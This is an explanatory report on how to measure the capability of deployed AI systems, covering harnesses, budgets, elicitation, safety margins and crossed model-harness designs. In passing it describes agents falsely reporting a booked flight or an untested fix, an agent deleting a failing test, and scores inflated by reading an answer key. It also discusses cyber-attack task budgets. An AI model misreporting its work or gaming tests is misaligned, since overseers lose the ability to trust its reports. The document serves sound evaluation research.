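# Measuring the capability of deployed AI systems that combine models, tools, people and infrastructure

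## The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model, the software that runs it, the tools it can use, the people who use and check it, and the organisation responsible for the results. Examples include chat assistants, coding agents that read and edit a company's programs, and automated services that handle refunds or book flights. Much of what buyers, regulators and researchers know about what these systems can do comes from tests, in which someone gives the system a set of tasks, grades its work and publishes a score.

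Test scores usually appear next to the name of a model. But the tester ran that model with particular prompts, software and limits, and the company that later deploys it will probably use different ones, along with its own staff and rules. To measure a deployed system, evaluators therefore need to state exactly what was tested, estimate what each part contributed, and justify any conclusions they draw from the test about the system in use. They need names for the parts to do this.

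### From the model outwards

The *model* is the trained network alone. A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for people who build agents, points out that the model has no memory between calls and no loop.

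Turning those probabilities into text requires a *sampling* rule. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token. Others draw tokens at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers. Some produce several complete answers and keep the best. The model also needs a *prompt*, the text that goes in, and in a commercial product the user writes only a little of it. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex puts general instructions, tool descriptions, a notice about permissions and the name of the current folder before the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

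The *harness* is the software around the model. It builds the context (everything the model receives at a given step), runs the tools, keeps the memory and determines when to stop. Many engineers call it a scaffold, and usage has not settled. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from and "harness" for the layer that handles execution, but also records a broader use in which "harness" covers everything except the model. The broad sense is more convenient for measurement because a tester who swaps one agent product for another usually changes both layers at once. An *evaluation harness* is separate software that hands out test tasks, records the attempts and grades them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two kinds of harness and adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model together.

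*Tools* are functions, such as a shell command, a web search or a calculator, that the harness can call for the model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness makes the call. *Permissions* determine which requests the harness will carry out, and on which files, networks and accounts. *Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop harmful use or harmful mistakes. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes guardrails that developers train into the model from guardrails outside it. It also counts guardrails, tool access and user interaction among the things that make a system's capabilities differ from its model's.

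Codex runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine. Bolin explains that the sandbox does not cover tools the user connects from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore be accurately described as running in a sandbox even when the sandbox does not cover all of its tools.

*Human operators* write the requests, approve or refuse actions, and check the work. The *organisation* decides what the system may access, who reviews its output and what happens when something breaks. Several organisations are often involved. Xia and Zhu list the producer that develops the AI, the provider that sells a product based on it, the deployer that makes it available to staff or customers, and the user. They add the "affected entity", which bears the consequences and may have had no say. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The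 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, conclude that none of these actors alone can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure.

### One repair, from request to release

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to fix their company's login page, which lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Anthropic uses a very similar fault as a sample test task.

The harness first builds the context, which ends with the employee's request. The agent is more likely to succeed if the request names the page and gives the steps to reproduce the fault. A vague request such as "Login is broken" lowers the chance of success unless the agent asks what the employee means. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends testing whether an agent asks a clarifying question or guesses. Every model also has a context window, which limits the number of tokens it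 can handle in one call, so once a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. If that version omits an unusual detail about how the company stores passwords, the model will have to find it again.

The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool. For example, it might request a tool to read the file that handles authentication. A stronger model will pick the right file more often, though the sampling rule makes the choice partly random. An early wrong guess is especially harmful because every later step builds on it.

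The harness then checks whether the request is permitted and, if it is, runs the command, stopping it if it takes too long. With a working copy of the company's test suite, the agent can try the empty password and reproduce the fault. If the tests need a package from the internet and the sandbox blocks network access, the same model has to make the repair without being able to run the tests.

The output goes back into the context, the harness calls the model again, and the loop continues until the model returns a message with no tool request. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Clear error messages help at this point, unless the harness cuts them off halfway. The closing message does not show whether the repair worked. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state in which it left the environment. An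 agent can say that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a coding agent can report a fix that it never tested. Google suggests checking whether an agent that has changed a build file runs the local validator before declaring the work complete.

A person now reviews the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this a human in the loop, meaning that people keep the authority to approve an action before it takes effect. A reviewer who knows the software may notice that the patch rejects empty passwords on the website but still accepts them in the phone app, which no test covered. A tired reviewer with forty changes waiting may approve it. The report's glossary calls this tendency automation bias, which means relying on an automated system without scrutinizing its output enough.

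Last, the company releases the patch, and its release procedures also affect the result. Releasing the patch to 1% of customers first, and being able to roll it back quickly, limits the damage if it locks people out. But if a correct patch waits three weeks for a release slot, the login stays vulnerable in the meantime, and the deployed system fails its customers even though the model, the harness and the reviewer all worked correctly.

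### One model, three set-ups

The repair involves many parts, but simpler skills might depend on the model alone. Arithmetic is a good way to test this, for example by asking one model to calculate 4,817 × 936.

In the first set-up, the prompt calls for an immediate answer, so the model has to produce the leading digit of a seven-digit number before it has written down any work. In the second, the prompt calls for step-by-step reasoning, so the model can write 4,817 × 900 = 4,335,300, then 4,817 × 36 = 173,412, and add them to get 4,508,712. Each step is easier, and each result stays in the context for the next step to use, but an error in any step makes the final answer wrong. In the third, the model can also use a calculator. It then only has to copy the numbers into the request correctly and copy the result into its answer.

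Give a thousand such questions to each set-up and there is every reason to expect three different scores from one unchanged network. None of the three is the model's "real" arithmetic score. Even the barest of them depends on a prompt and a sampling rule that somebody chose. A score belongs to a *configuration*: one exact choice of model, harness, tools, settings and budget. Which configuration is the right one to test depends on the question. A teacher who wants to know whether the network has learned long multiplication should take the calculator away, and an accounting firm should leave it in. (Published scores tend to come from somewhere near the best configuration the developer found.)

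*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term "compound AI system" to a 2024 essay from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group, which described how performance gains increasingly came from systems of several components rather than from language models alone. In November 2024, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts gave a lecture titled "Large Language Models Get the Hype, but Compound Systems Are the Future of AI" (*Selected talks*). An August 2025 blog post in Potts's *Curios* applies the term to products that most people call models, including GPT-5.

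Chen and colleagues write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, such as tools, retrievers and other models, and D is the design that connects them. The formula doesn't include the reviewer or the release schedule in the login example, so a deployed system, as defined above, includes more than a compound system.

### Capability, propensity, reliability and risk

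*Capability* is what a configuration can achieve on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions and within a stated budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise includes the words "in specific conditions" in its definition. A capability claim about the coding agent might be that it can repair authentication faults in a codebase of this size, given this harness, a working test suite and an hour of computing.

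*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, having a capability, from performance, showing it. A genuine success demonstrates both, but a failure may have a cause other than a lack of competence. Anthropic gives the example of a test in which an agent must write a script but isn't told where to save it. The test checks only one location, so a capable agent that saves the file elsewhere fails. Anthropic adds that, with current models, a task that fails on every one of many attempts is more often broken than too hard. Because performance can fall short of competence, evaluators use *elicitation*, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance.

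*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. An agent that can repair the login check may also be able to delete the failing test, and how often it deletes the test instead is a matter of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is capable of assigning staff to tasks well but assigns them badly because it favours one gender or age group.

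They also give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model of capability, which they take from educational testing, is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the system, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With propensities, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

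P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely when θ lies between the lower limit b_l and the upper limit b_u. The factor A raises the peak to 1, and an adjustment makes the slope a steeper when the band is narrow. As b_u goes to infinity, the second curve goes to 1 and the formula reduces to the capability model.

One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system would be wrong to take the first option, and a reckless one would be wrong to take the third. On their scale of risk aversion, the acceptable range for this item is −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the adjusted formula gives success probabilities of 1 for a system at −1, about 0.54 for one at 1 and about 0.04 for one at 3. All three systems could be equally good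 at calculating expected values.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one pole or the other, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did separately. That prompts could do this suggests that a propensity, like a score, belongs to a configuration. The instruments are still rough. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities and had a language model judge the acceptable band of each test item without seeing the band its generator had intended. The judge matched both limits of the intended band exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one level on both for 83.2%, but the scale had only seven levels.

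*Reliability* is how consistently a system achieves a result across repeated attempts and changed conditions. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on a task 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. This figure matters to a customer who needs the refund desk to work every time. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who can try three patches and keep the one that works. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the 75% rate applies to the single task in question. An agent could also average 75% across a test suite by always solving three quarters of the tasks and never solving the rest. Its chance of solving a randomly drawn task three times in a row would be 75%, not 42%.

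*Risk* depends on where a system is used as well as on what it can do. Xia and Zhu define risk assessment as identifying events that could lead to harm and evaluating their likelihood and consequences. A coding agent may have the same success rate on an office lunch menu as on a hospital's drug-dosing software, and a bad patch may be equally likely to get past the reviewer in both places, but in the hospital it could kill someone. No benchmark of the agent measures that difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" for this sort of reason, because benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict either usefulness or risk in the real world.

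## Which system a capability claim describes

Announcements and news reports usually credit a score to a model. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 99.9% and 62.7%. Both are correct, because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses.

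Results like these support the view that capability belongs to systems rather than models. The argument for that view has two premises.

### The argument and a test case

The first premise, that a model does nothing without a configuration, is hard to dispute. It held even for the simplest of the arithmetic set-ups. Researchers can avoid sampling by reading off the probability that the network gives to the correct next token, but they still have to choose the preceding text.

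The second premise is that different configurations of one model get different scores. This is an empirical claim that could be false for a particular model and task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
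|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The two headline figures come from different rows of the table, but at equal effort the gap still ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

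A score describes a model in a particular configuration. With a 36-point gap between configurations, the model's name alone doesn't identify what was measured. A comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that its own coverage repeated it. But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retained reasoning and compaction made a threefold difference. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still an eightfold improvement over Sol, so the mixed comparison exaggerated real progress.

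Models still have capabilities of their own. When two models get different scores in the same harness with the same settings, the difference comes from the models, apart from chance. More precisely, a model has a profile, which is a function that assigns a score to each configuration, and any published score is one point on that profile.

### Three objections

Nobody can test every system built on a model, because companies and hobbyists build new ones every day, most of them privately. A regulator who tried would never finish, so no rule should require it. But a test of one system still doesn't describe all the others. Evaluators therefore have to choose which configurations to test based on what they want to know; a hospital buying one system, for example, needs to test only that system.

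A second objection is that all of these systems share the same model. If the model has learned to find a certain kind of software flaw, every product that uses it may be able to do the same. It is also more practical to deal with a few developers than with thousands of customers. European policy follows this reasoning. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, not to AI systems.

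This is a strong argument for making developers responsible, but a rule about models still requires someone to test configurations. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to the people who might misuse the model and to its expected use. The methods it lists include changes to computing budgets, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning (further training of the network). Almost all of these change the system around the model.

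The third objection, that the system has no clear boundary, is the hardest to answer. If the harness counts as part of the system, there is no obvious reason to exclude the search engine it queries, the user or the user's colleagues. A wide enough boundary would include most of the economy.

The tester has to choose the system boundary and state it. A reasonable rule is to include only what the decision at hand could change. For example, a company choosing between two coding agents can leave out its own test suite, because both agents will use it, but the company would need to include the test suite if it were deciding whether to invest in a better one.

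ARC Prize had to make this kind of distinction when it also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own solvers there, including ones for mazes, combat and moving patrols. The people who had set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* makes a different distinction, separating the tested system's identity (its version, architecture and any fine-tuning) from its "operational context", which includes tools, settings and the computing budget. Either approach works if readers can see what is counted as part of the system and what is not. The objection still has some force for deployed systems, where people and procedures matter and nobody can list everything that affects the result.

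### Two legitimate questions

People who ask what an AI system can do may have either of two questions in mind. The *deployment question* is how well a given system performs with the harness, permissions, staff and budget it has in deployment. The *ceiling question* is how well the best possible system built on the same model could perform.

The researcher Andy Arditi has written the link between published scores and the ceiling question as a formula:

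reported score(m) ≈ max over s in S(m) of score(s).

Here m is the model and S(m) is the set of systems that anyone could build on it. Developers tend to publish a result near the best they found, so the score reported for a model is roughly a maximum. The purpose of a test usually narrows S(m), as when a teacher bans calculators to test arithmetic.

The "≈" hides an important gap. Testers never search all of S(m). They search a smaller set T, and since every system in T is also in S(m),

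max over s in T of score(s) ≤ max over s in S(m) of score(s).

Testing gives only a lower bound on a system's capability ceiling. Trying another configuration can raise the best result found so far or leave it unchanged, but it cannot show that this result equals the ceiling.

Even the lower bound can be set too high, because measured scores include luck. Suppose that twenty configurations all have a true success rate of 50% and that a tester runs each one once on 100 tasks. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 59% on average, so the tester will overestimate its success rate by about nine points. Running the winner again on fresh tasks corrects this. Successes must also be genuine, so a score that an agent raised by reading the answer key doesn't support a higher bound.

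An upper bound on capability has to come from another source. A benchmark's maximum score doesn't limit ability, so Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well it would do on harder games. A provider can limit capability by shrinking S(m), for example by withholding a tool the task requires. If the score stops rising as testers add resources, that is useful evidence of an upper bound, but it doesn't cover harnesses that nobody tried.

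The deployment question suits a purchaser. A firm that wants an agent to fix its login page needs to know how often that agent succeeds in the firm's own codebase, at a price the firm will pay. That success rate must count the failures that a best-case figure leaves out. The purchaser's system is a member of S(m), so its performance may fall below the ceiling but can't exceed it.

A decision to release a model calls for the ceiling question, because other people choose the configuration after release. The set S(m) depends on the kind of release. Publishing the weights lets anyone fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can limit tools, watch for misuse and change the rules later, but it also needs to ask the deployment question about those safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*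 (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends settling which decision a test will serve before designing it. In its example, a programmer employed at a power plant or similar facility might use AI to attack it. Moving undetected from one machine to another is a critical skill in that case, but finding out about the target from outside is not, because the attacker already works there.

The same published score is therefore likely to be too high for a purchaser with an ordinary harness and a modest budget, and too low for a regulator worried about a patient attacker with a large budget.

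### Elicitation and safety margins

Evaluators try to close the gap between the capability they have measured and the system's maximum capability. They raise this measured lower bound through further elicitation, then add a safety margin for whatever the elicitation missed.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra protection once some system built on it can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks. The developer's own best configuration completes 30%. The developer estimates that a determined outsider could add 15 percentage points, and that better harnesses will add 10 more before the next round of tests. The total is 55%, which exceeds 50%, so the developer should act now. In general, if τ is the danger level, e the allowance for elicitation and g the allowance for growth between tests, the alert threshold is τ − e − g, or 25% in this example.

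Developers' published frameworks include safety margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. The same framework acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than the developer does. The review gives it only 50% on this criterion because the developer doesn't justify the claim that its elicitation matches what attackers would do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. It also explains that it is hard to test whether a model has reached a threshold because the threshold may be abstract, ethics or cost may rule out testing the whole harmful task, and nobody can run the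 tests constantly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the EU code must similarly use risk tiers with built-in safety margins to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

A margin can also make an evaluation too strict. Gekker and colleagues warn that this restricts useful models and may lose evaluators the trust they need when a real danger appears. They recommend testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, and agreeing on the threshold before anyone sees the results. The margin's weak point is the elicitation allowance e, an estimate of what other people could achieve with methods the evaluator hasn't tried. The best evidence on its size comes from experiments with budgets.

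### How budgets change the answer

A budget limits how much money, time or computation a system may use, and how many attempts it gets. Testers often measure computation by counting the tokens the model reads and writes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness and five runs per task in each of two conditions. The harness reported whether each answer was correct in one condition and only acknowledged the answer in the other. They also used existing data from two sets of cyber tests.

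The measure is a curve of average score against token budget instead of a single score. If run i ends with credit s_i and first earns that credit after κ_i tokens, its score at budget t is s_i when κ_i ≤ t and zero otherwise. The average over all runs is the score the tester would have reported if every run had been stopped at t tokens. The gains in score from going beyond the usual published budgets differed greatly between benchmarks.

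| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
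| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The small gains matter just as much, because they show that the second premise has limits. On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times larger barely changed the result, so a reader who ignored the token limit there would miss little.

To judge whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers calculated the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

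slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

A score that rises from 60% to 62% when the token budget doubles has a slope of 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. A slope below 1 counted as weak growth. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models examined still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds even for the one harness used.

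In cyber testing, the token budget makes a large difference to measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with 80% probability. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, the trend in task length was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the hardest ones first. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when budgets rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no special skill needed from the operator.

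Attackers can easily afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular, which ran its own tests in parallel, add that until late 2025 a larger budget rarely helped, because many models soon got stuck. A developer that based its token budget for elicitation on those older models would have set it far too low for the newer ones.

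There are still good reasons to test at a low budget. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens for its time-horizon estimates and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. A common limit also makes models easier to compare, which is the purpose of ARC Prize's Standard harness too. But the resulting ranking holds only for that budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, because newer models tend to make better use of large budgets.

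The number of attempts needs the same care. Letting a model submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it. The first figure is relevant to a programmer whose tests can reject a bad patch, but much less so to a patient with a medical question, who has no such checker. Even without feedback, the main results credited any correct submission, including one the model later replaced with a worse answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Crediting the best submission makes sense for measuring a system's ceiling, but a purchaser usually receives the last one.

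### Two or five of 68 problems

FrontierMath Erdős illustrates all of these limits. It is a set of 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

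The researchers also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures. The three additional solutions cost at least $363 each, so none would have fitted within the official limit. Chance also affected the results, since only one of three attempts succeeded for two of these three conjectures, and a single attempt at a problem like that will usually fail even with enough money. The researchers completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the conjectures Astra never solved, 172 attempts in all.

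The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each distinct problem solved, though some of that money was spent solving the same problems again. Irregular's "cost per success" similarly divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which is useful to a buyer. One of the six disproofs of problem 74 cost only $47, but a buyer who doesn't know in advance which problem will be solved also has to pay for the failed attempts.

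Even the $300 limit was ambiguous. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 during this run at an actual cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the score once they knew the real prices. At the original rates, the score would have been three of 68. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because the model paced its work by a budget display that understated its spending.

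The answer to the deployment question is two for this harness and budget. The same model's ceiling is at least five, and nobody knows how much higher it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the two figures separately and qualifies its claim with "in this scaffold, at this budget".

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes work by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't raise the lower bound for Astra, but it does show how quickly a claim about what "AI" can solve goes out of date.

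### What a complete claim must state

A reader can use a capability claim for a decision if it includes the following:

- The exact model, including its version and any fine-tuning. A name may not be enough: AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks.
- The harness, the prompts, and settings such as reasoning effort. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, leaving out the harness hides a difference of at least 36 points.
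- The system boundary, with the tools, permissions and human help inside it. The agent in FrontierMath Erdős worked alone and had no internet access. The one in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which covers a related set of open problems, has web search.
- The tasks, how the testers chose them, and when. Thomas Bloom picked the 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, so 3% is not a success rate for open problems in general.
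- The budget for each attempt in money, tokens and time, the prices used to calculate it, and the number of attempts.
- The feedback the system received during the run, and whether the score counts its first, last or best answer.
- The result as a number of successes out of a number of tries, with the variation between repeated runs.
- The question the score is meant to answer. If it is the deployment question, the claim should explain how the tested configuration differs from the one in use. If it is the ceiling question, it should describe how hard the testers searched, whether the score was still rising when they stopped, and what margin they added.

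## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

A capability claim that names both the model and the harness still describes only one configuration. A company that is unhappy with its coding agent could replace the model, the harness or both, and a single score doesn't show which replacement would help. The company needs to know how the score changes when only one part changes.

Published scores seldom show how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the harness, because the two usually change together. Suppose one developer reports 70% for its model in its own harness, and a rival reports 65% for a different model in a different harness. The five-point difference could come from the models, the harnesses, how well each developer matched its model and harness, or luck.

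### Fixed-harness and crossed designs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two designs as valid. In one, the *fixed-harness design*, testers run every model in the same harness and disclose which one. ARC Prize's Standard harness serves this purpose. But the resulting ranking holds only for the harness used, which may suit some models better than others.

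In a *crossed design*, testers run every model in every harness on the same tasks. This requires more runs, since five models and four harnesses make twenty configurations, but it shows whether the ranking of the models stays the same when the harness changes. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues ask testers to use the same task order, computing environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules throughout.

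### Dividing up the variance

An invented example shows what a crossed design can reveal. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Average | 55 | 54 | 54.5 |

Model A's average is half a point above the overall average and model B's is half a point below it, so the variance due to the model is 0.5² = 0.25. The variance due to the harness is also 0.25. If these two effects simply added up, model A in harness 1 would score 54.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 55.5, but it scores 60, which is 4.5 points more. Each of the other three scores also differs from its predicted value by 4.5 points. The variance due to the *interaction effect*, the part of the result that depends on which model is paired with which harness, is therefore 4.5² = 20.25.

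Model A is one point better than model B on average across the two harnesses, but in practice a model runs in a particular harness. A company with harness 1 should choose model A, which is ten points better there, and a company with harness 2 should choose model B, which is eight points better there. Any ranking of the models therefore has to specify the harness, and vice versa.

The general formula has one more term. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model m in harness h on run r as

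y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr.

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the difference between the model's average and μ, and β_h is the same for the harness. The interaction γ_mh is whatever remains of the pair's average, and ε_mhr is the difference between a single run and that average. If every pair gets the same number of runs, the variance divides exactly:

total variance = model + harness + interaction + rerun.

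Estimating the last part takes at least two runs of each pair. With only one, chance variation is counted in the other three parts. Suppose that scores from repeated runs of any pair have a standard deviation of 4 points. Four pairs with identical true scores, run once each, would then show model, harness and interaction variances of 4 each, on average. The two values of 0.25 in the example would therefore be no evidence of a real effect, while chance alone would rarely produce a value as large as 20.25.

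Some studies report two simpler numbers, *harness variance* and *model variance*. Harness variance is the variance across harnesses for one model, averaged over the models. Model variance is the variance across models for one harness, averaged over the harnesses. In the example, both are 20.5. Wang and colleagues prove that both include the interaction between model and harness, so harness variance exceeds model variance only when the harness effect exceeds the model effect. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that the model and the harness matter equally, or that neither matters much except in combination.

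### The case for the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often matters as much as the model or more. They reason that a model sees files and test results only through the context that the harness builds at each step. If a command fails, the harness determines whether, when and in what form the model sees the error. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't react to a failure that never appears in its context, and a long task gives such failures more chances to occur. The claim doesn't cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is far ahead of the rest.

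Zhang and colleagues support their claim with public results from SWE-bench Pro. In SEAL, a standardised harness for that benchmark, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six models in SEAL. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that teams with different engineering budgets built these harnesses, which differ in many ways at once. The comparison also makes the choice of model look less important, because the models at the top of a ranking tend to have similar scores.

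They then ran their own crossed design on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real open-source software. Each figure below is the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal harness keeps the whole history, never retries a failed tool call and never checks the model's work. The improved harness condenses the history, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

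Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Harness variance averaged 18.5 and model variance 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Applying the full decomposition to the nine averages gives about 16.7 for the harness, 1.8 for the interaction and 0.6 for the model. Unlike in the invented example, one harness, the full one, is best for all three models. Judging by the logs, this is probably because it flagged failed edits and useless test commands while the agent could still correct them. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or broke something else.

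The ratio of 7.8 depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses ranging from a bare loop to an elaborate one, which made a high ratio very likely. The grid shows that harness engineering can add around ten points, but not how much the harness matters among the products a buyer would consider. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio is universal. They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, which is a single success in 200 attempts.

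### Reruns as a yardstick

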